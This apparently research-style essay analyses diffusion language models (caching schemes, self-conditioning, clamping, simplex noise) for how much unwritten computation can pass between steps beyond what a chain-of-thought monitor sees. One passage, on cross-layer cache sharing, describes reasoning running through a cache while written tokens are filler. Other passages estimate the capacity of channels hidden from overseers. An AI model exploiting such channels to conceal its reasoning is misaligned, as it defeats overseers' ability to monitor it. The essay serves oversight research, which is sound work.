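There is little evidence in the accuracy figures that stale entries already help. The largest gain came from dKV-Cache on HumanEval, where LLaDA's score rose from 39.6% to 46.3%. Ma and colleagues take this and a smaller gain on GSM8K as a hint that the model uses long contexts inefficiently. But HumanEval has only 164 problems, so LLaDA solved just 11 more. Fast-dLLM's cache changed LLaDA's score on the same benchmark by less than two percentage points.

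### Checking the argument against each method

Fast-dLLM fits the argument straightforwardly. Each layer reuses the entries it stored, and a full recomputation after each block replaces them, so they last for only one block.

With dKV-Cache, information can pass from one cached entry to another, because a masked position reads stale entries at one layer and the method may later save that position's own entries at a higher layer. Each transfer still goes to a higher layer, and the refresh every eight steps clears the cache. One version never refreshes the prompt entries, but these are harmless because they come from the first pass, when the response was all masks, so they are the same in every run with that prompt and answer length.

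Some methods also save the outputs of whole layers. Reusing the saved output of layer l as the input to layer l + 1 in a later step still moves information up by only one layer. Elastic-Cache does this when it refreshes from saved hidden states, so its chains are no longer than the others. However, its refresh starts partway up the network and leaves the saved values in lower layers unchanged, so old information can remain afterwards, possibly until the end of the run. The argument also covers dLLM-Cache, provided it reuses everything it saves at the same height in the network.

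The rules that decide when to refresh a cache can also carry information between steps. EntropyCache bases its decision on the word probabilities, which come from the top of the network, and the decision affects the next pass from its lower layers up. This path from top to bottom bypasses the canvas, but it carries only one bit per step. Elastic-Cache uses the most-attended word at each layer to choose which positions to recompute in the next step, which amounts to a short list of positions, at most one per layer. A strict measure of depth would count both paths, because it measures the length of a chain regardless of how much information the chain carries. In practice, both paths carry too little information to hold much reasoning. An overseer can log them, and a fixed refresh schedule removes them altogether.

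### Caches shared between layers of different depth

The argument fails if a lower layer can read what a higher layer saved. MBaert's LessWrong post *Recurrent KV-cache sharing may undermine the bounded-depth argument for CoT monitorability* (9 September 2026) describes how this can happen in looped transformers, which are autoregressive models that run the same layers several times for each token. Suppose a model runs ten loops per token but has cache slots for only five, and reuses the slots in rotation. Loop 6 then overwrites what loop 1 saved, so when the model processes the next token, loop 1 reads what loop 6 saved for the previous one. That result can pass through the loops to loop 6 again, which saves it for loop 1 of the following token, and so on.

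Each token adds about five loops to the chain, so a 1,000-token text could allow a chain of about 5,000 loops, even though no token gets more than ten. MBaert points out that the written tokens could be arbitrary filler while the reasoning runs through the cache. The paper on Huginn, the looped model whose cache scheme the post discusses, says that this sharing creates a computation deeper than the number of loops. *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth* makes the same point and says that depth in such a design would grow in proportion to the number of tokens.

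MBaert also tested whether OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra might work this way, using long chains of arithmetic that the model had to solve without writing out any steps. Astra could handle chains about three to four times as long as the next best OpenAI model. This is weak evidence about its design, because MBaert found that Astra could use statistical shortcuts on some of the tasks, and OpenAI says that the depth of Astra's computation is within a factor of two of GPT-4's. OpenAI didn't specify whether that depth covers one token or a whole text.

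The same thing could happen in a diffusion model. If layer 3 could read what layer 20 had saved in the previous step, a result could go from layer 3 to layer 20, return to layer 3 and go up again. Each step would add about 17 layers to the chain, and 48 steps would add about 800. None of the caching methods described above is known to do this, but caches take up a lot of memory, and sharing entries between layers would reduce it. *Stochastic KV Routing* (Filippova, Grangier and colleagues, 2026) proposes such sharing in autoregressive models for this reason. If each layer reads only entries from its own height or below, a chain can't return to a lower layer, so sharing saves memory without giving the model a longer run of unwritten reasoning.

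## What does self-conditioning add?

With the caching methods above, a result from the upper layers can return to the first layer only as a token. Self-conditioning lets it return without first becoming a token. Chen, Zhang and Hinton (2022) introduced the technique in *Analog Bits* after noticing that ordinary diffusion sampling is wasteful. The sampler uses each clean estimate to decide which way to move the noisy vectors and then discards it, so the next pass starts from the noisy vectors alone.

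Some of the estimate does get through in those vectors, but very little at a time. DDPM, a widely used update rule, moves from noise level t to a slightly lower level s like this:

$$z_s = \frac{\sqrt{\alpha_s}\,\beta}{1-\alpha_t}\,p + \frac{\sqrt{1-\beta}\,(1-\alpha_s)}{1-\alpha_t}\,z_t + \text{fresh noise}, \qquad \beta = 1-\frac{\alpha_t}{\alpha_s}$$

where p is the clean estimate. With 1,000 steps on the common cosine schedule, the step halfway through multiplies the estimate by about 0.004 and adds fresh noise with a standard deviation of about 0.056. If the numbers in an embedding are around 1 in size, the noise is more than ten times as large as the estimate's contribution. A guess that stays the same for hundreds of steps will gradually move the vectors, while a detail that appears in one step's guess is probably lost.

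### Two passes in training, one in sampling

Self-conditioning gives the network its previous estimate as an extra input:

$$f(z_t, t) \;\rightarrow\; f(z_t, \tilde{x}, t)$$

Chen and colleagues join $\tilde{x}$ to the noisy vector, so each position enters the network with twice as many numbers as before. Sampling then works as follows, counting steps forward:

$$p_0 = 0, \qquad p_n = f(z_{n-1}, p_{n-1}, t_n), \qquad z_n = \text{Update}(z_{n-1}, p_n)$$

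Each pass receives the estimate from the step before, except the first, which has no earlier estimate and receives zeros. The network still runs once per step, so self-conditioning adds negligible computation.

To reproduce this loop faithfully in training, developers would have to run the sampler through many steps for every example. Chen and colleagues use a shortcut:

1. Take a clean example x, pick a noise level t at random and add noise to get $z_t$.
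2. Set $\tilde{x}$ to zeros.
3. On about half of the examples, run the network once on $(z_t, 0, t)$ and put the result in place of the zeros. Apply a stop-gradient, so that no learning signal passes back into this first run.
4. Run the network on $(z_t, \tilde{x}, t)$, compare the output with x and update the weights.

On the other half of the examples, the network learns to work without an estimate, as it must at the first sampling step. The extra run needs no backward pass, which limits the added training time. Chen and colleagues put the increase at less than 25%, and Dieleman, Sartran and colleagues (2022) measured 10 to 15% in *Continuous diffusion for categorical data*.

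### Raw estimates and soft embeddings

*Analog Bits* applied the method to images and captions, writing each pixel value or token as a string of bits and treating the bits as real numbers. Strudel, Tallec and colleagues (2022) brought it to general text in *Self-Conditioned Embedding Diffusion for Text Generation*. Their model, SED, runs Gaussian diffusion over fixed word embeddings from a separate pretrained model. At each position, SED estimates the clean embedding as a vector, and the sampler joins this raw vector to the noisy one for the next pass. SED converts vectors to words only after the last step. It also changes the training slightly by learning from the outputs of both passes.

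SED worked best with embeddings of 32 numbers. Even at that size, with 16 bits per number, the vector fed back at each position can hold 512 bits, compared with the roughly 15 needed to identify one of SED's 32,000 tokens.

CDCD, built by Dieleman and colleagues, learns to predict tokens, as ordinary language models do, so it has a probability for every token at every position. It feeds back a soft embedding, as DiffusionGemma does. TESS, which runs diffusion over scores for the whole vocabulary, has its own variant of self-conditioning.

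In theory the two kinds of feedback are the same. SED learns by minimizing the squared distance between its guess and the true embedding, and the best guess under that rule is the average of the possible embeddings weighted by their probabilities, which is a soft embedding. With an imperfect network they can differ, because only a raw estimate can land on a point that no weighted average of the embeddings could produce. A soft embedding can still vary a lot, because CDCD's embeddings have 256 numbers and the network can shift the average by adjusting the small probabilities of thousands of unlikely tokens.

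### What it gained in 2022 and what it gains now

Strudel and colleagues trained SED with and without self-conditioning and scored the generated text by its negative log-likelihood under a 70-billion-parameter autoregressive model, where lower is better. Real web text scored 1.81.

| SED runs diffusion over | Without self-conditioning | With self-conditioning |
|---|---|---|
| Bits | 7.01 | 6.05 |
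| Random embeddings | 6.80 | 5.31 |
| Pretrained embeddings | 5.66 | 4.57 |

A model can lower this score by repeating itself, but the variety of words in SED's text stayed close to that of real text when it used embeddings. With random embeddings and no self-conditioning, the model produced strings of loosely related words. Adding self-conditioning produced grammatical sentences that made no sense together, and then adding pretrained embeddings kept whole paragraphs on topic.

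These models were small by today's standards, and 4.57 is far from 1.81. But Shabalin, Elistratov and colleagues (2026) found the same pattern in newer tests, reported in *Why Gaussian Diffusion Models Fail on Discrete Data*. They trained three models on Wikipedia and measured MAUVE, here on a scale of 0 to 100, where higher is better. Training usually supplies an earlier estimate for half of the examples. They also tried 95%, because the sampler supplies one at every step except the first.

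| Model | No self-conditioning | 50% of examples | 95% of examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diffusion-LM (embeddings learned with the model) | 1.2 | 12.1 | 27.8 |
| TEncDM (BERT word embeddings) | 3.1 | 44.5 | 46.5 |
| TEncDM (BERT vectors that reflect context) | 70.1 | 87.3 | 90.1 |

The two models that work with plain word embeddings are nearly useless without self-conditioning. Moving from 50% to 95% made training take 13% longer.

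### Why text gains more than images

Chen and colleagues justified self-conditioning as a way to avoid losing information. Dieleman and colleagues saw it as a better use of the network's capacity, since the network can refine its previous estimate instead of building a new one. Shabalin and colleagues object that neither explanation accounts for why the method matters so much for text and so little for images. They looked for the cause using a toy language with 16 symbols and sequences of eight. Only 16,384 of the roughly 4 billion possible sequences are valid, so they could compute the perfect clean estimate at any noise level. A sampler that used perfect estimates always produced valid sequences, while a trained network did so 79% of the time.

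The successful and failed runs looked alike through the first half of sampling. They diverged when the noise had fallen to between 50% and 40% of its range, which is when the noisy data splits into clusters, one for each possible answer. The network got little training on points between the clusters, so a run that lands there gives it unfamiliar input, gets a bad estimate back and cannot recover. Images have fewer such gaps, because a picture slightly different from a real one is usually still plausible.

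Self-conditioning helps at this stage by tying each estimate to the previous one. In the toy language, it brought successive estimates closer together and raised the share of valid sequences, though the model then produced fewer distinct ones. Shabalin and colleagues add that the network has two inputs and can rely on the previous estimate when the noisy vector is unfamiliar. The third row of the Wikipedia table fits this account, since vectors that reflect context vary smoothly, leave fewer gaps and benefit less from self-conditioning.

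Results on images conflict. Shabalin and colleagues report that self-conditioning gave no benefit. Chen and colleagues had found a clear benefit on small ImageNet pictures with ordinary continuous pixels, where it improved FID (a distance between generated and real images, where lower is better) from 6.10 to 4.24 with a fast 20-pass sampler. The gap argument therefore probably explains why text gains more, but self-conditioning must also help in some other way.

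The benefit of self-conditioning also depends on the prompt. Shabalin and colleagues saw a large gain on summarization, a smaller one on generating code from a description, and little or none on translation and paraphrasing. They suggest that a prompt that leaves little choice about the output keeps the network accurate even on unfamiliar input. If self-conditioning mainly served to extend a long computation, we would expect it to help with hard problems whose answers the prompt fully determines. The tests included no such problems, but on the tasks they covered, the carried estimate seems to work mostly as a stabilizer.

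### When the estimate comes from a noisier step

Chen and colleagues noted that the training shortcut differs from real sampling. In training, both passes see the same noisy vectors, but in sampling the estimate comes from the previous, noisier step, so it is a worse guess than the ones the network saw in training. The difference is small with hundreds of steps and large with five.

In *FastDiSS*, Nguyen-Cong, Kieu and Thanh-Tung (2026) tested this on German-to-English translation by comparing the usual sampler with one that runs the network twice at every step, first with zeros and then with the resulting estimate, as in training. The usual sampler did worse than the two-pass sampler when it had few steps. The two-pass sampler's translation quality dropped slightly between 20 steps and 5 and was otherwise stable. It also used twice as much computation per step, which may explain part of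 its lead.

Their remedy keeps the usual sampler and makes training harder. The first pass receives a noisier input than the second:

$$z_t' = \sqrt{\alpha_t}\,\lambda_t\, x + \sqrt{1-\alpha_t}\,\sqrt{1+\gamma_t^2}\;\epsilon$$

With $\lambda_t$ between 0.90 and 0.95 and $\gamma_t$ between 0.15 and 0.35, the perturbation shrinks the signal by 5 to 10% and enlarges the noise by 1 to 6%, so the first estimate resembles one from an earlier step. FastDiSS scored 32.46 on the BLEU translation measure with 5 steps and 32.81 with 20, compared with 33.61 for an autoregressive Transformer. Its scores also depend on a second technique, which adds noise to words the network already gets right, so they don't show how much the perturbation contributes.

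Too many steps can also make the output worse. When Chen and colleagues scrambled the bit codes for pixel values, so that similar colors no longer had similar codes, the images became over-smoothed as they added steps. FID worsened from 8.76 at 100 steps to 38.44 at 400 and 58.45 at 1,000. They trace this to the way the sampler feeds estimates back. A network that learned to use one earlier estimate can evidently behave quite differently when its own estimates are fed back hundreds of times.

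### A long chain, trained one link at a time

After three steps, the estimate is

$$p_3 = f(z_2,\; f(z_1,\; f(z_0, 0, t_1),\; t_2),\; t_3)$$

Self-conditioning feeds each estimate from the last layer into the first layer of the next pass. This forms a chain of computation that runs through every layer at every step and gets longer as sampling continues. In continuous diffusion, the noisy vectors already form such a chain, but a weak one, and self-conditioning adds a noise-free copy of the estimate. In a model that otherwise carries only tokens between steps, self-conditioning creates a dense channel.

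Training covers only a single link, $f(z_t, f(z_t, 0, t), t)$. The inner pass always starts from zeros, so the network never practices on an estimate that itself came from an earlier estimate. In sampling, every pass from the third onward receives one of those. The stop-gradient matters even more. If the learning signal could flow along the chain, the effect of the weights $\theta$ on the estimate at step n would have two parts:

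$$\frac{dp_n}{d\theta} = \frac{\partial f}{\partial \theta} + \frac{\partial f}{\partial p_{n-1}} \cdot \frac{dp_{n-1}}{d\theta}$$

The first part of the gradient trains the network to make better use of the estimate it receives. The second part would train it to produce estimates that are more useful to the next pass, but the stop-gradient removes this part. The network is therefore trained only to make each estimate match the finished text. Some newer methods keep the second part.

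Take the problem 17 × 6 + 5 again, and suppose the first pass gets as far as 102. If the finished text contains only the answer, 107, the estimate has no proper place for 102, because training penalizes putting it where the answer goes. But if the text includes the working, the estimate can hold 102 in its position before the sampler has chosen a word there, and the next pass can add 5. So an ordinary self-conditioned model can carry intermediate results before the sampler commits to them, as long as they belong somewhere in the text it predicts.

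That does not rule out other content. The network may learn to exploit whatever its estimates reveal, such as which alternatives it was weighing. Small deviations also add little to the loss. In SED, an estimate that differs from the best guess by a vector $\delta$ raises the loss by only $|\delta|^2$, which is 0.003 if each of the 32 numbers is off by 0.01. But the first pass would learn to encode information in those deviations only if training rewarded it for doing so, and self-conditioning as Chen and colleagues designed it does not. Nguyen-Cong and colleagues found that the older estimate looked roughly like the current one plus Gaussian noise, as one would expect if it held only a rougher guess, although a code could also look like noise.

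The two-pass samplers offer a rough test of whether the carried estimate matters as memory. They start each step from zeros, which cuts the link between steps so that only the noisy vectors carry information forward. Nguyen-Cong and colleagues got better translations this way when steps were few. Chen and colleagues used a weighted combination of the two passes, and the best FID improved from 8.76 to 7.87 on the scrambled images but worsened from 4.84 to 5.15 on images with ordinary bit codes. Cutting the link did little harm in either case, but both samplers used twice the computation, which may have compensated for the loss, and neither experiment used problems that take many steps of reasoning.

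## What survives when noisy vectors are pulled back to word embeddings?

Without self-conditioning, a continuous diffusion language model passes only its noisy vectors, one per token, from each step to the next. How much of what the network computes survives depends on how the sampler mixes each estimate of the clean vector with the old noisy one, and on whether it first moves that estimate to a word's embedding.

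### What one update keeps

The DDPM rule in the previous section also shrinks the clean vector as the noise grows. Leaving out the shrinking changes only the units and makes the rule easier to read. The noisy vector is then $z_t = x + \sigma_t\epsilon$, where x is the token's embedding and $\sigma_t$ is the standard deviation of the noise. A step down to noise level $\sigma_s$ computes

$$z_s = (1-r)\,p + r\,z_t + \sigma_s\sqrt{1-r}\;\epsilon, \qquad r = \frac{\sigma_s^2}{\sigma_t^2}$$

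The first term adds the new clean estimate p, which depends on the prompt and every position. The second keeps part of the old vector, including its noise and whatever earlier steps added. The last is fresh noise and contains nothing the network computed.

Applying the rule n times gives

$$z_n = \sigma_n^2\left[\frac{z_0}{\sigma_0^2} + \sum_{k=1}^{n}\left(\frac{1}{\sigma_k^2}-\frac{1}{\sigma_{k-1}^2}\right)p_k\right] + \text{accumulated noise}$$

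The vector is a weighted sum of every estimate so far, plus noise. If each step halves the noise variance, the latest estimate has a weight of one half, the one before it a quarter, and so on. The next pass receives only the total, but an overseer who saves the vectors and the random draws can recover each estimate exactly by subtracting the other terms.

### When the last vector is not a word

Li, Thickstun and colleagues (2022), in *Diffusion-LM Improves Controllable Text Generation*, trained Diffusion-LM, an 80-million-parameter model that learns its word embeddings, of 16 or 128 numbers each, together with the network. After the last denoising step, the model picks the most probable word at each position. This should be easy if the final vector lies on a word embedding, but the vectors often did not correspond to a single word.

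Li and colleagues suspected the standard training objective, which trains the network to predict the average of the next, slightly less noisy vector. Only its terms near the end of denoising penalize predictions that fall between words. They instead trained the network to predict the clean embedding at every noise level, with the loss $\|p - x\|^2$. They also added a rounding loss, $-\log p_\theta(w \mid x_0)$, which trains a softmax to recover the right word $w$ from the clean vector $x_0$. Dieleman and colleagues point out that an extra loss of this kind also helps when the embeddings are free to change during training, because the model could otherwise minimize squared error by making them all the same, leaving nothing to predict.

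These changes affect training, while Diffusion-LM's other remedy, clamping, changes what passes from one step to the next. The sampler replaces each clean estimate with the nearest word embedding before it updates the vector.

### Two words on a line

Suppose the vocabulary has two equally likely words, with embeddings at −1 and +1, and the text has a single position. The perfect clean estimate is then $\tanh(z/\sigma^2)$. At the start, z = 0.4 and the noise variance is 4, so the estimate is 0.10, which means a 55% chance that the word is +1. The variance then falls to 2 and then to 1, so r is one half both times. To keep the arithmetic easy to follow, the table leaves out the fresh noise, which would have a standard deviation of 1.0 in the first step and 0.71 in the second.

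| | Without clamping | With clamping |
|---|---|---|
| Starting vector | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| First estimate | 0.10 | 0.10, clamped to 1 |
| Vector after step one | 0.25 | 0.70 |
| Second estimate | 0.12 | 0.34, clamped to 1 |
| Vector after step two | 0.19 | 0.85 |

Clamping removes the graded estimate. An estimate of 0.9 would also have become 1, so the clamped term doesn't show that the choice was nearly even. But the resulting vector, 0.85, is still not a word embedding. The two clamped estimates supply 0.75 of it, and the remaining 0.10 comes from the starting vector. A run that started at 0.2 would choose the same word both times but end at 0.80, so two runs can agree on every word and still give the next pass different inputs.

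When the sampler clamps to word embeddings at every step, the network contributes only one word per position per step to the noisy vectors, and the rest is random noise. An overseer could print those words and, with the random draws, rebuild the vectors. This makes a fully clamped model more like a token-only design than its dense vectors suggest, though the early words would be close to guesses and might tell a reader little. The words and random draws are not enough if the sampler also feeds back an unclamped estimate through self-conditioning.

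The main text of Diffusion-LM gives an even shorter rule:

$$z_s = \text{Clamp}(p) + \sigma_s\,\epsilon$$

Here the old vector's term drops out, and each state is a freshly noised copy of one row of words. The appendix describes sampling with both terms, as in the example.

Fresh noise also limits what an unclamped estimate can pass on. If P is the average squared size of the numbers in the estimate, standard information theory caps what one step can transmit at

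$$\tfrac{1}{2}\log_2\!\left(1 + P\left(\frac{1}{\sigma_s^2}-\frac{1}{\sigma_t^2}\right)\right) \text{ bits per number}$$

In the example, the cap is 0.16 bits in the first step and 0.29 in the second, but identifying one of the two words takes one bit. The noise will therefore almost certainly hide the difference between an estimate of 0.10 and one of 0.12.

### Score interpolation and the distance from real words

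CDCD, the DeepMind model that feeds back soft embeddings, has no clamping in its standard form, and its sampler adds no fresh noise. It works with the score, the direction in which a noisy vector should move to become more probable. If the network knew that the clean token was word i, with embedding $e_i$, the score would be $(e_i - z)/\sigma^2$. Since it has only a probability $p_i$ for each word, Dieleman and colleagues average the possible scores, which they call score interpolation:

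$$\hat{s} = \sum_{i=1}^{V} p_i\,\frac{e_i - z}{\sigma^2} = \frac{\hat{x} - z}{\sigma^2}, \qquad \hat{x} = \sum_{i=1}^{V} p_i\,e_i$$

The average reduces to an arrow pointing from the noisy vector to the soft embedding $\hat{x}$. Following it for one step gives

$$z_s = \left(1-\frac{\sigma_s}{\sigma_t}\right)\hat{x} + \frac{\sigma_s}{\sigma_t}\,z_t$$

so the clean estimate and the old vector mix as before. The method also lets CDCD train with cross-entropy, the ordinary next-token loss of language models. Cross-entropy pushes embeddings apart, the opposite of the collapse that squared error causes, and so CDCD fixes their length to stop them from growing without limit.

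The vectors between denoising steps can lie very far from any word embedding. CDCD's embeddings have 256 numbers with a typical size of 1, so each embedding is 16 units long. The noise added to each number starts at a typical size of 300 and falls to 1. Even at that last level, a noisy vector is about 16 units from its own embedding, as far as the embedding is from zero. The word can still be identified, because noise spread over 256 directions almost never points toward another word. Dieleman and colleagues report that the original tokens remain perfectly predictable at this noise level, though not when embeddings have only 16 numbers.

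The soft embedding doesn't match a word's embedding either until the network puts nearly all the probability on one word. An even split between two unrelated words gives a vector about 11 units long, shorter than any real embedding. Dieleman and colleagues see this as a strength because the sampler can keep several possibilities open and commit to words only at the end, while a masked model has to write a word or leave a blank.

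With a sampler that adds fresh noise, at most about 185 bits per position could pass through unseen over an entire run, found by summing the cap above over CDCD's whole noise range. At about 15 bits per token, that is enough for about a dozen tokens where a plain masked model writes one. CDCD's deterministic sampler removes the cap. The old vector still obscures the new estimate, but the network receives the old vector as input when it computes the estimate and could in principle compensate for it. Only the precision of the arithmetic then limits what gets through. CDCD's training does not reward the network for using this capacity.

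### Did clamping help?

The evidence on clamping dates from 2022 and is mixed. Li and colleagues proposed it to reduce rounding errors. They worried that clamping from the start would force word choices before the model had determined which words to use, but found that clamping at every step didn't hurt performance much.

Dieleman and colleagues measured the effect in CDCD, averaging over five runs. They scored generated text by its negative log-likelihood under an autoregressive model (lower is better) and by its entropy, which reflects how varied its words are.

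| | Negative log-likelihood | Entropy |
|---|---|---|
| Real text | 3.389 | 7.179 |
| CDCD without clamping | 4.392 | 7.237 |
| CDCD with clamping | 3.881 | 6.770 |
| CDCD without clamping, score temperature 0.9 | 3.838 | 7.028 |

Clamping made the text more probable but much less varied. It was rejected because, as the last row shows, a score temperature of 0.9 gave slightly more probable text and kept more of the variety. Score temperature scales the arrow toward the estimate. Clamping also altered the estimates that CDCD received through self-conditioning, which may explain part of the lost variety. Clamping seems to have little benefit as a sampling trick, which matters for oversight because a developer would lose little by keeping the graded estimates.

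### Plaid and the order in which words settle

Gulrajani and Hashimoto (2023), in *Likelihood-Based Diffusion Language Models*, trained their model Plaid on a bound on the likelihood of the text itself:

$$-\log p_\theta(w) \;\le\; \mathcal{L}_{\text{prior}} + \mathcal{L}_{\text{decode}} + \mathcal{L}_{\text{denoise}}$$

The first term of Plaid's bound measures how close the noisiest vectors are to pure noise. The second measures how well the model recovers the words from the least noisy vectors, and the third is the squared error of the clean estimate, weighted by noise level. Because the bound applies to the words themselves, a model can't lower it by collapsing the embeddings, so Plaid learns them without any extra constraint. Small embeddings worked best, and Plaid uses 16 numbers per token.

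Learned embeddings determine the order in which a text takes shape. Gulrajani and Hashimoto explain that words with distant embeddings become distinguishable early, under heavy noise, while neighbors separate only near the end. If "cat" and "dog" are neighbors, a half-denoised vector can indicate that some such animal belongs in the sentence without settling which one, whereas a masked canvas has no symbol for this partial information.

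Like CDCD, Plaid uses a soft embedding as its clean estimate. Plaid does this because a network that outputs the vector directly has to memorize the exact values of every embedding. Plaid also adds a term to each word's score that decreases as the word's embedding gets farther from the noisy vector. The old vector that passes through the update therefore affects the next word probabilities directly, as well as through the transformer layers.

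At the end of sampling, Plaid decodes the words with the whole network instead of looking up each vector separately. The network can use the other positions to resolve an ambiguous vector, so sampling can stop at a higher noise level, before every vector is close enough to an embedding for a lookup to work. An overseer can use the same decoder on vectors saved at any step, but it returns the model's guess at the words, which may leave out some of what the vectors hold.

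Gulrajani and Hashimoto tested each choice by removing it at equal compute. The negative log-likelihood of held-out text rose from 3.89 to 4.54 without learned embeddings, to 4.25 without soft embeddings and to 4.03 without the network as final decoder. Halving the compute raised it only to 4.01. Their largest Plaid model, with 1.3 billion parameters, beat the 124-million-parameter GPT-2 on six benchmarks. But Plaid needed about 64 times the compute of an autoregressive model to reach the same likelihood, which gave continuous diffusion a reputation for scaling badly.

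### The continuous models of 2026

Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) reopened the question in *Continuous Diffusion Scales Competitively with Discrete Diffusion for Language*. They gave Plaid the same transformer architecture as current discrete models, renamed it RePlaid, and trained all the models on the same data with the same compute budgets. RePlaid still passes vectors of 16 numbers and its previous estimate from one step to the next, and picks words only after the last step. The table gives the perplexity bound on web text (lower is better) for models of about 100 million parameters, and the compute each design needs to match an autoregressive model.

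| Model | Main state between steps | Perplexity bound | Compute needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autoregressive | | 17.5 | 1× |
| RePlaid | Noisy embeddings | 22.1 | 20× |
| RePlaid without self-conditioning | Noisy embeddings | 23.6 | 27× |
| MDLM, improved training | Tokens and masks | 23.1 | 14× |
| Duo | Tokens, with random-token noise | 25.2 | 22× |
| LangFlow | Noisy embeddings | 32.2 | |

RePlaid beats MDLM on perplexity only with self-conditioning. Without it, RePlaid is slightly behind, even though its noisy vectors have more capacity than MDLM's tokens and masks. Part of the gain from self-conditioning may not come from memory, because likelihood tests of the original Plaid computed the earlier estimate with a second pass at the same noise level. RePlaid's lead is also narrow. GenMD4, another masked model, reached a perplexity of 21.8 with a learning-rate schedule that Yang and colleagues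 left out of their ranking because it speeds up convergence.

Most of RePlaid's performance comes from its embeddings. When Yang and colleagues froze them at random values, the perplexity bound rose from 22.1 to 39.4. The learned embeddings grouped words by part of speech and concentrated most of their variation in about seven directions. The intermediate vectors therefore end up in a space with some meaning a person could recognize, at least at the level of grammar.

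RePlaid also did well on generated text. Without self-conditioning, it beat Duo on MAUVE at every number of steps. With self-conditioning, it did even better from 64 steps up, but lost some quality at 512 and 1,024 steps as its text became less varied. On GSM8K, RePlaid with tuned temperatures and no self-conditioning solved 42.5% of problems by writing Python code, compared with 40.3% for the best discrete model.

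In *Denoising Hierarchical Representations*, Ollu and Komodakis (2026) compare several other continuous models from the same year. LangFlow predicts word probabilities at each step and turns them back into an embedding, as RePlaid does. ELF predicts the clean vector directly, as SED did, which makes its output layer smaller. CoBit uses bit codes like those of *Analog Bits*, and S-FLM keeps its vectors on the surface of a sphere. They report that CoBit had the strongest results of these models before their own work.

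Their method, H-CDLM, gives each position a second code that stands for a cluster of similar words. They build the clusters from another model's learned embeddings, add noise to both codes, and train one network to denoise them together. At the end, the sampler discards the cluster codes and decodes only the tokens. Clusters survive more noise than words do. As the noise falls, half the information about a token's cluster is settled at a noise level of 1.13, and half the information about its identity at about 0.89. Partway through sampling, the state can therefore specify a kind of word before the word itself, as in Plaid, but here the kind has its own part of the vector. An overseer could round that part to the nearest cluster and look up its words.

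Adding clusters to CoBit lowered its generative perplexity from 73.6 to 49.4 on one news dataset and from 71.1 to 50.4 on web text. Ollu and Komodakis measured both at the point where the generated text is as varied as real text. They report that CoBit with clusters also beats discrete models of similar size. Random clusters didn't produce the same gains, so the meaning of the clusters matters, not just the additional numbers.

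The claims on math are harder to reconcile. Ollu and Komodakis report 27.4% on GSM8K and say this exceeds all earlier continuous models, but RePlaid had reached 42.5% months earlier. Both groups trained on TinyGSM, a set of math problems with solutions in Python, so the difference probably comes from model size, training length or sampler tuning.

The samplers also differ in how much noise they add back, which determines whether the cap on hidden information applies. CoBit relies on churn, which raises the noise a little before each step and then removes it, and Ollu and Komodakis describe churn as essential to CoBit's quality. Yang and colleagues found that deterministic samplers gave RePlaid better text with few steps, while a noise-adding sampler did better with many. So developers have a reason to leave noise out when they want speed and to add it when they want the best text from a long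 run. The added noise wipes out fine detail in the vectors.

*Distilled Continuous Diffusion Language Models Can Write Code in Few Steps* (2026) starts from a Plaid-type model and speeds up generation through distillation, in which a model learns to reproduce in a few steps what another does in many. If generation takes only one step, the noisy vector that enters the network is pure noise, and there is no earlier denoising step to carry anything over from.

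## What is carried when the state is a distribution over the vocabulary?

The continuous models above add noise to word embeddings, whose individual numbers have no labels. Another family adds noise to a much longer list with one number for each word in the vocabulary, so a person can see which words have the highest numbers.

Suppose the vocabulary has only three words, "cold", "mild" and "hot". A guess at one position is then three probabilities that add up to 1, such as (0.2, 0.7, 0.1), and every possible guess is a point in a triangle. At a corner, one word has all the probability. Halfway along the edge between "cold" and "hot", those two words have 50% each, and at the center all three are equally likely. With V words, the shape has V corners and is called the probability simplex. A diffusion model's state at a position can be anywhere inside the simplex, even though each word in written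 text is a corner.

### Adding noise to a word

Gaussian noise could make a probability negative, so these models add it to logits instead. SSD-LM introduced the approach for text in 2022, and Karimi Mahabadi, Ivison and colleagues (2023), in *TESS*, extended it. Both models turn a token w into a list with one high score:

$$s_i = \begin{cases} +k & \text{if } i = w \\ -k & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

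TESS sets k to 5, so "mild" becomes (−5, 5, −5). Training then adds noise as in other Gaussian models, with a standard deviation scaled to k:

$$S_t = \sqrt{\alpha_t}\,S_0 + \sqrt{1-\alpha_t}\;\epsilon, \qquad \epsilon \sim \mathcal{N}(0, k^2)$$

If $\alpha_t = 0.5$ and the noise draws are 2, −4 and 5, the noisy logits are (−2.12, 0.71, 0), which softmax turns into 4% "cold", 64% "mild" and 32% "hot". The model averages the three word embeddings with these weights, adds a vector for the noise level and feeds the sum to the transformer. The transformer learns to predict the original word by minimizing cross-entropy.

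SSD-LM writes blocks of 25 tokens from left to right, while TESS denoises the whole output at once and adds self-conditioning. On a paraphrasing task, TESS scored 30.2 BLEU, compared with 22.9 for SSD-LM and 30.4 for BART, an autoregressive model. Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues attribute part of the gain to the simplex, which needs no clamping or separate decoder to convert back to words.

Although each number in the state belongs to a known word, the state is hard to read in the early denoising steps. With a vocabulary of 50,000 words, the largest noise draw is usually about 4.2 standard deviations above zero, which is enough to push some random word above the right one until $\alpha_t$ reaches about 0.8. Before then, an overseer who prints the top word of the noisy state will mostly see noise, so it is better to print the network's own prediction.

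### What TESS hands to the next step

TESS keeps very little of that prediction. The sampler takes the word with the highest logit, rebuilds its list of +k and −k scores, and adds noise for the next level:

$$S_s = \sqrt{\alpha_s}\,\hat{S} + \sqrt{1-\alpha_s}\;\epsilon$$

If the network gives "mild" 50% and "hot" 40%, the sampler uses "mild" and drops the 40%. This is the same as clamping in Diffusion-LM's shorter rule, so at each position the network contributes only one word to a state with tens of thousands of numbers.

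Self-conditioning adds a second path. TESS could have joined the previous prediction to the noisy logits, as Chen and colleagues do, but this would have doubled an already very long input. It averages two distributions instead:

$$p_{\text{avg}} = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(\text{softmax}(S_t) + \text{softmax}(\hat{S}_{\text{prev}})\right)$$

Suppose the noisy state gives (0.04, 0.64, 0.32) and the previous prediction was (0.10, 0.30, 0.60). The model averages the two to get (0.07, 0.47, 0.46), then uses these weights to average the embeddings. The network receives only the blend, so it can't directly separate the contributions of its earlier prediction and the noise to the 0.46 for "hot".

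The paper uses the same symbol for the prediction in both formulas, and for sampling it defines that prediction as a list of scores with +k for the top word and −k for every other word. Taken literally, the formulas imply that self-conditioning also passes on only one word per position, so an overseer could record everything the network contributes as text. If the software feeds back the raw logits instead, self-conditioning passes on graded weights.

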